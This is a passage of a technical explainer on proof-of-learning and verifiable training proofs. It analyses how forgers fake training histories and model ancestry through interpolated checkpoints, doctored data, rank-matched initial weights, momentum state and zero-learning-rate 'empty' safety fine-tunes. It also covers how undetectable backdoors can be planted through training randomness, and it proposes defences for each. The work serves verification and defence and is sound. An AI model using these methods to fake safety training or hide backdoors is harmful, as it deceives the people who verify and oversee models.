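db > d₁(d + b).

The left side counts the input values the forger can change. The right side counts the equations that must hold to keep every hidden unit's input and the gradient of the first layer's weights unchanged. MNIST images have 784 pixels. With 8 hidden units and a batch of 32, the forger has 25,088 values to change and 6,528 equations to satisfy, so infinitely many forged batches exist. With 100 hidden units, the batch would need at least 115 images for the values to outnumber the equations.

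Most of these solutions are not valid images, because pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody has an efficient way to find a solution that meets this requirement, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that forging gradients requires easily identifiable anomalies in the data. A training circuit should therefore check the data's format, because accepting any number as a pixel removes the main obstacle to exact forging.

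### Comparing the rivals' datasets

In an ownership dispute, the verifier can compare the data both sides submit to look for tampering. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that share patient data and train separate diagnostic models. One hospital trains a good model, and the other uses a forged log to claim it. If the forger has perturbed the shared data, the verifier can see that one dataset is a slightly altered copy of the other, but can't immediately tell which is the copy.

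A forger can avoid even this comparison. Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two parts with no images in common. The honest trainer used one part and the forger doctored the second, so neither dataset was an altered copy of the other. The forged logs still passed. The forger's images only have to produce very small gradients at the invented checkpoints, so they need no connection to the images that trained the model.

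Zhang and colleagues add that a verifier who knew the dataset beforehand could defeat the attack by checking the forger's data against it. Suliman and colleagues point out that the attack does not guarantee that pixel values in the doctored images stay within the valid range of 0 to 255, and a single value outside it would expose the forgery.

### Committing to the data before verification

A verifier rarely has a trusted copy of the data in advance, but the trainer can commit to the data by publishing a hash of every batch during training. A log with different batches will not match the hashes, so a trainer who learns of a complaint a year later cannot swap out the disputed record in that log undetected.

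The commitment helps only if the trainer makes it before having a reason to cheat. Thudi and colleagues note that a trainer can leave the original log unchanged and create a second, forged one. A rule that each model may have only one log would prevent this, but they consider it difficult to enforce. A trainer who expects complaints could also prepare both logs from the start and publish only the hashes of the forged one.

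A forger can also commit to doctored data. If the forger alters the images before making the commitment, the dataset will still match it. Fang and colleagues warn that committing to a dataset will need particular care if the commitment is supposed to establish precedence.

If the commitment is a Merkle tree, the verifier can ask the trainer to reveal randomly chosen records, and a trainer who sorts the records by hash can prove that a particular hash is absent. Both checks have narrow uses. Zhang and colleagues' doctored images look the same as the originals, so a person inspecting a sample would probably miss the alterations. A proof of absence rules out only an exact copy, because changing one pixel or comma gives a record a different hash.

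### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for traces of the data in the model itself. They define a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their protocol, the trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The trainer also commits in advance to the random seed, which fixes the order of the data, so the trainer can't choose a convenient order later.

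The test relies on temporary overfitting. Just after a model trains on an example, it fits that example slightly better than comparable unseen examples, and the advantage fades as training continues. For each interval, the verifier measures the model's loss on the listed data at the checkpoints before and after. If the model trained on those data, the loss should fall by more than it does on similar data that the trainer held back. Measuring a loss takes only a forward pass, about a third of the computation of a training step, and a sample of examples is enough. The verifier can therefore test every interval and recompute only the suspicious ones.

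This gives the verifier a check on interpolated checkpoints that does not depend on δ. Moving in a straight line towards a stolen model improves the fit to many examples, so in each interval the model gains no special advantage on the data listed for it. The test can also expose a trainer who lists data that the run never used. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from proof-of-learning research.

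Small amounts of undisclosed data are much harder to find. If a trainer mixes in a few secret batches, the model will still have memorised all the listed data, so it passes the test. Recomputing the affected interval would reveal the difference, but only if the verifier picks that interval. A few secret batches may be enough to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A forger might also briefly train each interpolated checkpoint on its listed data to create the expected traces. This would require some real training, but perhaps far less than an honest run.

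### What a stage proof shows about its data

In a stage proof, the committed data must produce the committed output exactly. The trainer cannot list one batch and compute with another, or add a secret batch between two steps. This removes the mismatch that data forging relies on and makes the memorisation test unnecessary within the stage.

Even with exact arithmetic, different training data can produce the same new weight. In the one-weight model with a scale of 100, the correct answer y = 1.20 moved the weight from 1.57 to 1.47. Because the program drops digits, every y from 1.20 to 1.27 gives the same result, and only the commitment to the data distinguishes these eight values. Accidental matches are much less likely in a large network, where far more weights must match at once, but a smaller learning rate makes them more likely because rounding removes more of each gradient.

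A trainer can also make a forged claim about its training data true by training on the forged batches. Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation because it shows exactly which data went into a computation, but they point out that a trainer can still use the original run to find forged examples and then compute with those. Such a trainer would train once with the disputed record, find replacement batches that imitate its effect, and train again on the replacements. A stage proof for the second run would be correct. The committed data doesn't contain the record, but the record influenced the choice of batches, and some of its effect remains in the weights. Kong and colleagues' rebuilt models suggest how close the imitation can be on small networks.

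Doctored images satisfy the equations as well as photographs do, so the proof does not show that the data are natural. It also does not show that the model learned only from the committed data, because another model trained on undisclosed data may have written the labels. The statement being proved does not include the name that the trainer gives the dataset, so a commitment labelled "safety examples" may contain anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a verifier would also need restrictions on where the data came from, but they leave the form of those restrictions to future work.

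### A stage that changes nothing

A stage proof has no tolerance to exploit, so vanishing gradients and tiny learning rates do not help a forger reach a stolen model. But a forger can still use them to get a valid proof for a stage of training that leaves the model almost unchanged, because a step that hardly moves the weights is a valid training step.

The one-weight model shows two ways to do this. If the learning rate is zero, the update is zero for any data. If the learning rate stays at 0.10 but the trainer sets y to the model's own prediction of 2.04, the error is zero and the weight stays at 1.57. Both methods satisfy every equation and range check.

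A developer who must fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests before release could commit to a suitable dataset, run 1,000 steps with a learning rate of zero, and prove the stage. The chain would then contain a valid proof of a safety fine-tune, but the released model would behave exactly as it did before. This example is hypothetical and follows from what a stage proof establishes.

Suliman and colleagues remark that an extremely small learning rate in a training log might look suspicious, but a zero-knowledge proof can keep the learning rate in the witness, where the verifier never sees it. The verifier also cannot tell from the commitments whether the weights changed, because C_in and C_out use different random values and look unrelated even if they contain the same weights.

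Empty stages can also use a normal learning rate and data that look genuine. Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to the text it is given. If that text is a random sample of the model's own unaltered output, the gradient is zero on average, because the text already matches the model's probabilities. Training on a dataset of the model's own answers therefore moves the weights only through sampling noise, which larger batches reduce.

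Honest training can also produce small gradients, so they are not evidence of cheating by themselves. A model that already refuses dangerous requests has little to learn from more examples of refusal, and fine-tuning on them would barely change it. The verifier needs to distinguish this case from one where the model did not receive the training.

### Fixing the settings

The most direct defence is to make the settings public and write limits on them into the statement. The table lists choices that can make a stage empty if the prover controls them.

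| Choice left to the prover | How it can empty the stage | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Updates are zero or vanish in the rounding | Public schedule, fixed before the batch order |
| Number of steps | One step stands in for thousands | Public step count |
| Loss scaling, gradient clipping, frozen layers | Updates shrink or never reach the weights that matter | Public training program with these values fixed |
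| Selection of batches | The run never uses the relevant records | Every committed record appears once per epoch |
| Data | Gradients are close to zero | Evaluation before and after the stage |

For plain gradient descent, a verifier should check the learning rate and the step count together because they jointly limit how far the weights can move. If no gradient is longer than G, then n steps at a learning rate η move the weights by at most ηnG. The infinitesimal update attack uses a learning rate of one millionth and has gradients of length 8, so 1,000 steps can move the weights by at most 0.008. That is negligible compared with the distance between independently trained models, so a verifier who sees these settings can reject the stage without looking at the data.

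Requiring a minimum learning rate at every step would rule out many honest runs, because trainers often start with a low rate, raise it, and lower it towards the end. It is better to fix the whole schedule, or to require a minimum for the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The schedule must be fixed before anyone knows the order of the data. Otherwise a trainer could set the rate to zero only for the steps with safety examples and train normally on the rest.

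An upper limit on the learning rate is useful too, since a very high rate makes it easier for a prover to move the weights to a chosen destination with carefully selected data. Optimizers such as Adam need limits on their other settings as well. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so small gradients can still produce updates of normal length. But it also adds a constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero, and a prover who is allowed to set that constant very high can shrink every update.

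These limits ensure that training could have changed the model, but not that it did, because a model trained on data that produce zero gradients stays the same at any learning rate.

### Drawing the order after the data commitment

The order of the data affects what a model learns, even if the data themselves are unremarkable. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) demonstrated this. According to Thudi and colleagues' summary, an attacker who controls only the order can slow training, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that is not in the dataset. The attacker picks examples whose average gradient approximates a chosen gradient, much as a data forger does.

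Such an attack leaves no altered records to find. *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes an attack consisting of one harmless-looking line of code that sets the random seed, supposedly to make training more reproducible. A training log records the order of the training examples, but a list of indices does not show whether somebody drew that order at random or searched for it.

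The remedy is to draw the order from randomness that nobody knew when the trainer committed to the data:

1. The trainer commits to the incoming model, the data and the settings.
2. A public source that the trainer cannot influence then publishes a random value.
3. The training program derives the order of every epoch from that value, and the stage proof includes the derivation.

Hashing the data commitment is a weaker substitute for the public source, because trainers can keep committing to the same data with new values of r₂ until one gives the order they want. Placing a certain record in the first hundredth of an epoch, so that later training partly overwrites it, would take about 100 attempts. Doing this for ten records would take about 10²⁰, so the substitute protects against elaborate orders but not simple ones. Even with a public source, a trainer can abandon a draw and commit again.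 A public register of all commitments, including abandoned ones, would reveal this.

A random order also blocks the imitation described above, in which the trainer picks a replacement batch for each step, because the trainer no longer chooses which examples share a batch. But the trainer can still replace a record with a close look-alike throughout the dataset before committing to the dataset. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a trainer has removed records from a model, treats these as separate attacks. It chooses the batches with a verifiable random function, whose output looks random and comes with a proof that it was computed correctly, and it adds a similarity check to catch the look-alikes.

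All this has to happen before training starts. Once a training stage is finished, even an honest developer can't show that its data order was random. A verifier who accepts such a stage should treat the order as the prover's choice.

### Evaluating the model before and after

A trainer can still use data with vanishing gradients when the settings are fixed and the order is random. A verifier can detect the effect by asking for two more proofs, one for the incoming model's score on a test and one for the outgoing model's score on the same test. Both proofs must use the commitments from the stage proof so that the trainer cannot evaluate a different model. The verifier should choose the test questions after the trainer has published C_out. The protocol of Liang and colleagues already works in this order for a single model and takes little computation compared with proving the training steps.

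Small gradients can mean that a training stage was ineffective or that the model already met its safety goal. Safety test scores from before and after the stage distinguish these cases. If the model fails equally badly both times, the stage achieved nothing, whatever its proof shows about the steps. If the model passes both times, the stage may have been empty, but it was unnecessary.

A minimum distance between the incoming and outgoing weights is easier to prove than a test score, but it does not show that a safety fine-tune changed the particular behaviour it was meant to change. A trainer can meet a distance requirement by training on any unrelated text.

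The evaluation covers only what its questions measure. A trainer who knows the kind of test in advance can train narrowly for it, and a backdoor will not show up unless a question contains the trigger. The score also depends on the loss or grading rule that the circuit can express. Liang and colleagues prove a loss on given text, which shows the probability the model assigns to a particular refusal, but not whether it would refuse in its own words. Proving that would require a proof of both the text generation and the judgement on the result.

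## Checking the starting weights

A verifier can confirm every step of a training run and still accept a false claim about who trained the model, because the steps can start from any weights. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues describe a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps, logs them honestly, and claims that the run began from a lucky random initialisation. Recomputation succeeds at any tolerance, and a stage proof of the same steps would be valid, because the only false claim is about the starting weights. Choi and colleagues note that a thief can fake a training record with even less effort by declaring that the initial weights were the final ones.

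Fang and colleagues found that models trained with the same architecture, optimizer and data, but with different random initial weights and batches, consistently end far apart, at a distance comparable to the length of a model's own weight vector. If complete training runs do not reach each other's weights, an untrained random draw will not reach them in practice either. The verifier still needs a check that uses this as grounds for rejection.

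### Testing the values in each layer

Training from scratch usually starts from random numbers, drawn from a uniform or normal distribution centred on zero. The spread depends on how many inputs and outputs the layer has. Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the logged initial weights with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares a set of numbers with a claimed distribution. For each value x, let Fₙ(x) be the share of the layer's n weights at or below x, and let F(x) be the share that the distribution predicts. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

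D = maxₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|.

The p-value is the probability that genuine draws would produce a gap at least this large. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, 0.01 in the experiments. At that level, a layer with 10,000 weights fails if its gap is above about 0.016. The prover has to pick the distribution from a public list, because otherwise a thief could claim one with exactly the shape of the stolen weights.

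The test detects even a small amount of training. ResNet-20 failed it after seven steps on average and ResNet-50 after a single step, when both models were barely better than guessing. A stolen model therefore fails if the thief presents its weights as untrained. Pruned copies, in which the thief has removed some of the weights, also fail, as do the starting points that Jia and colleagues reached by running training backwards.

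Testing each layer separately at the 1% level also produces false alarms. In a network with 20 independently drawn layers, honest starting weights fail at least one test with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The 2021 paper recommends correcting for the number of tests only when the layers are not initialised independently, but independent layers need the correction too.

The test's omissions matter more to a forger. It counts how many weights take each value but ignores their positions, so swapping two weights within a layer leaves the p-value unchanged, even though a weight's position determines what it does in the network. The test also doesn't use the final model.

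### Genuine random values in a chosen order

Zhang and colleagues used this freedom to choose the starting weights for their interpolated logs. For each layer, their forger draws as many values from the claimed distribution as there are stolen weights. It then puts the largest value where the largest stolen weight is, the second largest where the second largest is, and so on. Each layer's values are therefore a genuine random sample, but their order is copied from the stolen weights.

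Here is the procedure for a layer with five weights:

| Position | Stolen weight | Random values as drawn | Same values in matched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the stolen weights | | 1.93 | 0.45 |

If the claimed distribution is uniform between −1 and 1, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.20 in both orders. With only five numbers, the test rejects at the 1% level when the gap exceeds about 0.67, so both orders pass. No other order of these five values is closer to the stolen weights.

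Once the ranks match, the remaining distance comes only from the difference between the two sets of values. If the stolen weights were distributed like fresh ones, a large layer's matched start would be almost identical to them. Training changes the distribution, so some distance remains. If the stolen weights have the same bell shape as fresh ones but twice the spread, matching the ranks cuts the distance by about 55%.

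In Zhang and colleagues' attack, starting closer to the stolen weights reduced the number of interpolated checkpoints needed. An exact stage proof rules out interpolation, but a matched start could still help a thief. It points in nearly the same direction as the stolen weights, so it may already perform well above chance. A short period of real training from there might produce a model about as good as the stolen one, and every step would be valid. A verifier who relies on statistics should therefore also check that the starting model is no more accurate than guessing.

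*A2-DIDM* (2024) describes stronger checks against initial weights that a forger has placed close to the final weights. It tests whether the initial weights are statistically independent of each other, and it measures how far fresh random starts lie from the final weights. In a large network, these random starts all lie at nearly the same distance, so a start matched to all of the final weights would stand out. The forger could respond by matching only some of them. Choi and colleagues consider statistical checks on the initial weights too loose in general, because a forger can pass them and still exploit the choice of those weights.

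### Expanding the start from a seed

Instead of judging whether the weights look random, the verifier can require the prover to produce them in a fixed way. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that expands a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. For a fresh start, the statement of the stage proof gains one condition, which is that the prover knows a seed s such that

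W₀ = Expand(s).

Expand runs the generator and converts its output into the standard distribution, in the number format of the training program. The program must specify the generator in advance, since a prover who supplied the generator could build the stolen weights into it. If the prover reveals the seed and the random value in C_in, this part needs no proof, because the verifier can expand the seed and recompute the commitment. The initial weights contain nothing learned from the data, so revealing them usually discloses little.

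This condition stops a forger from arranging the starting weights, so a forger who wants them in the same rank order as the stolen weights has to find a seed that produces that order. Five weights have 120 possible orders, so about 120 attempts would be enough. But for a network with 270,000 weights of similar size, even the best of four billion seeds would give starting weights only about 0.6% closer to the stolen weights than a typical seed would.

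Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand).

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins strings. The prover picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that an honest trainer can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. A verifier who has the hashes of the examples can recompute the seed. The scheme does this openly, without a zero-knowledge proof.

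Deriving the seed from the data also makes doctored data harder to use. To make an example produce a particular gradient, a forger needs to know the model's weights when it trains on that example. Here the forger must fix the data before learning the initial weights, and changing a single bit of the data changes all of those weights. Examples that had the intended effect at almost any weights would get around this, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make them. The protection applies only to models trained from scratch, because a prover who fine-tunes an existing model knows its weights before choosing the data.

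The prover can still try many seeds. The 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion, and every trivial change to the data allows another 4.3 billion. Searching is easy if the prover can see the desired property in the initial weights. For example, getting the desired signs on 20 chosen weights takes about a million attempts, each of which only requires running the generator. A prover could also train several models from different seeds and submit the one whose behaviour it prefers, but each attempt then takes a full training run.

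The seed should therefore include randomness that the prover does not control. The public random value that fixes the data order can be reused for this. Before that value is published, the prover commits to a secret number, and the training program later hashes the two numbers together to get the seed. The secret number keeps the initial weights private, and the public value prevents the prover from searching through seeds. The prover has to commit first because if it could choose its number after seeing the public value, it could try as many seeds as before.

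### What control of the randomness can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a model by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. In its example, a bank pays a provider to train a model for approving loans. The provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the algorithm's random numbers from its own distribution. The finished model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but anyone with the provider's secret key can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

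The construction applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed while training adjusts the second. The provider hides a pattern in the fixed weights. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit's output, and so flips the network's decision. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. If they are right, no efficient test can find the pattern, even with access to all the weights and training data. By contrast, a verifier who runs the right test can detect a matched start.

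The provider carried out every training step correctly, so a proof of this would not help the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to prevent this attack in verified training. The verifier can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly, or a group of servers with at least one honest member can generate them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol. A practical way to show correct sampling is to prove that the numbers were generated from a seed. The hidden pattern would then have to appear in the generator's output by chance, which is so unlikely that searching over seeds would not find it.

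The result does not show that a trainer can hide such a backdoor in the initial weights of an ordinary deep network. Those networks usually train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor survives gradient descent. The guarantee also depends on unproven hardness assumptions. The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built small versions with at most 128 input dimensions, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests did not flag the altered weights. The researchers did not test the hardness assumption or whether the backdoor survives further training.

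### Starting from an existing model

A fine-tuning stage starts from a trained model, which would fail the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test by design. The verifier instead needs to check that the committed incoming model is exactly the model the prover names.

If the model is public, the verifier can download it, convert it to the training program's number format by a public rule, and check that C_in opens to the result. If the model is private, C_in must match the output commitment of a stage that someone has already proved. When both stages use the same commitment, the verifier only compares two short strings. If the prover committed to the model again with a new random value, it must also prove that both commitments contain the same weights.

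The equality has to cover everything that the training program carries from step to step, including the optimizer's running averages. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, keeps an average m of past gradients and uses it for each update:

m′ = 0.9m + g, w′ = w − ηm′.

In the one-weight model, the weight is 1.57, the gradient g is about 1.09 and the learning rate is 0.10. Suppose the verifier has checked the starting weight but lets the prover choose the starting average, m. If the prover sets m = −5.99, the new average is −4.30, and a single valid step takes the weight to 2.00, the stolen value. In a full network, the average has one entry for every weight, so it can hold an entire stolen model. The statement must therefore require the averages to start at zero or to equal those committed to in the previous stage.

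Some stages combine old and new weights. In low-rank adaptation, the frozen weights need an equality check, and any added matrices that start out random need a proved seed.

### The first checkpoint

Every chain starts from a checkpoint with no earlier stage. The chain proves that the stated training turned this checkpoint into the released model, but the prover needs a separate proof to show how the checkpoint was made. Without that proof, a thief can commit to a stolen model as the first checkpoint, train it honestly and prove every later step. This is the same attack as the lucky initialisation, except that the thief provides cryptographic proofs instead of a log.

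What was in the first checkpoint can survive a long chain of training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can efficiently convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent. The conversion adds redundancy so that changing any single weight does not affect the outputs. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so it is zero for any data and any loss function computed from the outputs. A prover who started with such a network could prove thousands of fine-tuning steps with genuine data and a normal learning rate, and the last model would be identical to the first.

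A verifier who requires a standard architecture may be able to exclude such a network, and testing the model before and after each stage would show that its behaviour had not changed. Neither check reveals where the first checkpoint came from. For a model trained from scratch, a proved seed with outside randomness settles that question, because a known generator then produced the checkpoint. If the chain begins with a published model, checking that the first checkpoint equals that model confirms which one was used, but the verifier has to trust the publisher about everything before publication.

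## Telling an original history from one made afterwards

A prover can pass every check described so far and still have built the history backwards. Even if the training program is public, the starting weights come from a seed with outside randomness, and every step is correct, the prover may have already held the final weights and searched for a path that ends at them. Such a path is a valid witness, so a sound proof system accepts it.

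*Proof-of-Learning* lists this attack as stochastic spoofing. Unlike a thief who presents stolen weights as a lucky random start, a stochastic spoofer doesn't have to lie about the starting weights, only about having trained the model. The attack is worthwhile if knowing the final weights lets the thief find a path to them with less computation than honest training takes.

### A definition of cheap histories

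Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, turn this condition into a definition. Take all valid histories that use a dataset D and end at the weights W_T. Honest training produces some of these histories more often than others, and E is its average cost. Let F be an algorithm that receives D and W_T and returns a valid history P, which costs C(P) to compute. F is *c-cheap* if its histories satisfy

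average of C(P) < c · E, where 0 ≤ c < 1.

A 0.1-cheap algorithm, for example, would produce valid histories with less than a tenth of the computation that honest training takes. The 2021 scheme's precedence claim holds only if no c-cheap algorithm exists for any c below 1.

Fang and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove this, but they derived two properties that any such algorithm must have. One is a kind of stability, meaning that the forger's histories crowd into a small set that honest training rarely reaches. Suppose honest training costs 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the forger's histories always cost just under 50. Honest training would then produce histories that cheap at most 4% of the time. Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier might use this to recognise spoofs. (Their general bound adds a term for the spread of the forger's own costs. The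 derivation appears to require subtracting it, which makes the guarantee weaker when those costs vary.)

The other property concerns someone who trains honestly over and over, hoping to get a history that happens to take less work. With the same numbers, they would need at least 27 runs for a two-in-three chance of getting one with half the usual work, even if every run ends at the right weights.

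Both results follow from the rule that a quantity is rarely many standard deviations from its average, and neither depends on any fact about neural networks. Both also tie the work required to the finished history. A forger who saves work by claiming fewer steps produces a visibly short history, but one who finds a full-length path by a clever calculation might produce a history that looks ordinary.

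A complete answer would require a better theory of optimization. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and many training paths lead to each of them. Nobody knows whether knowing a minimum helps in finding other paths to it. Fang and colleagues compare the problem to knowledge transfer, in which one model learns from another. Most transfer methods preserve only the model's behaviour on typical inputs, while a forger has to reproduce every weight. Convex models are simpler because their loss has a single minimum. Two honest trainers who train such a model to convergence on the same data end at the same weights, so identical weights are not evidence of copying.

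The definition holds the dataset fixed. If the forger may invent data, cheap histories do exist for some models. Consider a linear model that has a list of weights w, predicts the sum of products w·x from a list of inputs x, and uses the same loss as the one-weight model. Its training step is

w′ = w − η(w·x − y)x.

To get from starting weights w to stolen weights w\*, the forger invents one example with input x = w\* − w and label y = w·x + 1/η. The error w·x − y is then −1/η, so the training step adds exactly w\* − w to the weights. Apart from rounding, one valid step on one invented example can reach any target, however many weights the model has. The trick fails if the forger must commit to the data before knowing the starting weights. No comparable formula is known for deep networks, so a forger has to search for data that works.

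### Attempts on deep networks

Attack I by Zhang and colleagues is such a search. The forger draws a random start, trains for a while on real data, and reaches some weights W. The forger then adds noise R to one last batch X with labels y and adjusts R to minimise

‖W − η∇L(X + R, y) − W_T‖ + ‖R‖.

If the first term reached zero, a single training step on the altered batch would produce the stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues warn that the optimization can take very long and sometimes does not converge. When they ran it for about as long as honest training takes, the Euclidean error on CIFAR-10 was 0.28 times the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for the honest log. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.66, compared with 0.33. Fang and colleagues could not get their version to converge. They write that Zhang and colleagues described the attack without evaluating it, which the CIFAR measurements contradict.

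Fang and colleagues explain the difficulty by counting dimensions. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so a forger who adjusts one image controls far fewer numbers than there are weights to match. The argument is weaker for a batch of 128 images, where the forger controls 393,216 numbers, more than the number of weights. Solutions may then exist, but they would have to be valid images, and the forger would still have to find them.

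Ordinary retraining does not lead to the stolen weights either. Fang and colleagues found that independently trained models were on average 71.5 apart for ResNet-20 and 58.1 apart for ResNet-50, with weight vectors about 55.5 and 44.6 long, respectively. The angle between two such vectors is about 80 degrees, so their directions are almost unrelated. A forger therefore has to use the stolen weights to steer training toward them.

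The simplest way to steer a model towards the target is to choose which real examples to train on and in what order. In Fang and colleagues' test, however, no single example's update brought the attacker's model closer to the target. When steps are small, averaging updates that all move the model away from the target also moves it away, so no batch of those examples would have helped. But the test covers only points along an ordinary training run, and a workable path might lead away from the target before returning to it. An attempt to synthesise data that would pull the model towards the target also failed.

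Another experiment let the forger control the optimizer, which the 2021 threat model does not allow. It used regularized nonlinear acceleration, which normally speeds up training by combining several recent updates with calculated coefficients. Ten times per epoch, the forger instead chose the coefficients that brought the model as close as possible to the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily but was still well above zero after 200 epochs, when the forger had used as much computation as an honest trainer. This is probably because combining updates can close only the part of the gap that lies in the directions those updates cover, and 78,000 updates cover at most 78,000 of ResNet-20's 270,000 dimensions.

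Fang and colleagues conclude that no practical method currently exists for deep networks, though they say other attacks are possible. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that several natural approaches fail on small image classifiers with fresh random starts. The experiments don't establish how much computation a better attack would need at minimum. The forgeries that Jia and colleagues tried in 2021 also failed, but better ones soon followed. It is also unclear how the results carry over to large models, where a forger has more weights to match but more data and settings to choose from.

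### What the forger pays for the proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that a forger would have to do almost as much work as the trainer to produce a proof, but this depends on the length of the run the forger claims. In most systems, proving a computation with n gates, or elementary operations, takes work proportional to n log n. For a forger, n is the size of the claimed computation, which may be much smaller than the original run, as it was in the logs that Zhang and colleagues forged.

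Suppose the trainer proves 78,000 steps and a forger finds a valid path of 780 steps. If each step has a billion gates, the forger's proof takes less than 1% as much work as the trainer's. At the 15 minutes per step that Abbaszadeh and colleagues measured, the forger would need about eight days and the trainer more than two years.

Because proving takes so much computation, a forger can also search longer and still do less work than an honest trainer. Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times the work of the computation it covers. If a forger spends 1,000 gradient computations on each step to find a path half as long as the original, the search alone takes 500 times as much work as the original training. Forging an unproved log this way would be pointless. With proofs, the forger's total is about 5,500 times the original training and the honest trainer's is about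 10,000 times, so the forger does about 45% less work.

The argument of Zhang and colleagues becomes much stronger if the statement fixes the number of steps and the batch size. The forger must then prove as large a computation as the trainer did, in addition to doing any search. Padding a short path with empty steps does not help, because an empty step takes as much work to prove as any other. The forger can still gain from starting later, because proof systems are getting faster. A forger who starts several years after the trainer may need far less work to prove the same number of steps.

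### Inventing a parent for a fine-tuned model

Making forgery expensive is a poor safeguard when the forger wants to falsify a model's ancestry. A company that built its model on a stolen base model might want to prove that it fine-tuned an open one instead. Fine-tuning is short, so the company may be willing to pay ten times its cost for a convincing false history. Such a history is not c-cheap, and it does not count as a spoof under the 2021 definition, which requires the forger to save resources. The verifier therefore needs some assurance that forging the link is infeasible at any reasonable price.

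Several features of fine-tuning affect how hard it is to invent such a link:

- **Both endpoints may be known.** The forger can calculate the exact gap between the claimed parent and the child, then look for data to close it. Deriving the starting weights from the data, which protects training from scratch, is impossible when the parent already exists.
- **The stage is short.** This lowers the price of the proof, but it also limits how far the model can move. With plain gradient descent, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and gradients no longer than 8 can cover a distance of at most 0.8. That is far too little to connect two independently trained networks, although it may be enough for two fine-tuned versions of the same base.
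- **Few weights may change.** Suppose only the last layer trains and turns 64 features into ten class scores. It has 650 weights, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in one CIFAR image, so the dimension argument no longer favours the verifier. If the forger also controls the optimizer's coefficients, about 650 updates in independent directions could be enough to reach the target.

The last feature seems the most useful to a forger, but all the frozen weights must be identical in parent and child, and a stage proof can enforce this. The forger therefore cannot use it to attach the child to an unrelated parent. If the models are closely related, however, the forger might invent the fine-tuning data or present one of two sibling models as the parent of the other. The experiments of Fang and colleagues do not settle how feasible this is, because they all begin from fresh random weights.

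### Judging rival records by their content

A verifier with two competing histories could look for traces of the real training data in each. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose such a test in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. Their verifier is an honest institution, such as a court or patent office, that must pick the real trainer from several claimants. They assume a stronger attacker than the 2021 paper did, one who knows the complete training algorithm and the random seed as well as the model and the training data.

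Two assumptions limit this attacker. The first is that no training algorithm reaches the stolen weights with less compute than honest training unless the weights are built into the algorithm. The second is that finding data that produce a chosen update takes more compute than running the training step, unless the step gives the same result for any data. Together, these assumptions exclude most of the valid low-compute histories that Fang and colleagues left as an open problem. But the second assumption is false for the linear model above, where finding the example takes less arithmetic than the training step. It is more plausible for the deep networks that Chang and colleagues tested, though they do not prove it.

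Chang and colleagues tested four attacks. Attack 1 trains forwards with an extra loss term that pulls the model towards the stolen weights. The 2021 paper dismissed this approach because the log has to include the loss function, but Chang and colleagues let provers submit training code as executable programs, which can hide the term. Attack 2 is the infinitesimal update attack. In Attack 3, the prover submits interpolated checkpoints without any data. Attack 4 starts from the stolen model and trains backwards towards a genuine random start, using false labels and a loss term that pulls the weights towards that start.

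Attack 4 also defeated an earlier scheme, *Provenance of Training without Training Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints. With five epochs between checkpoints, the honest and forged records matched on five of the properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, is supposed to be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one.

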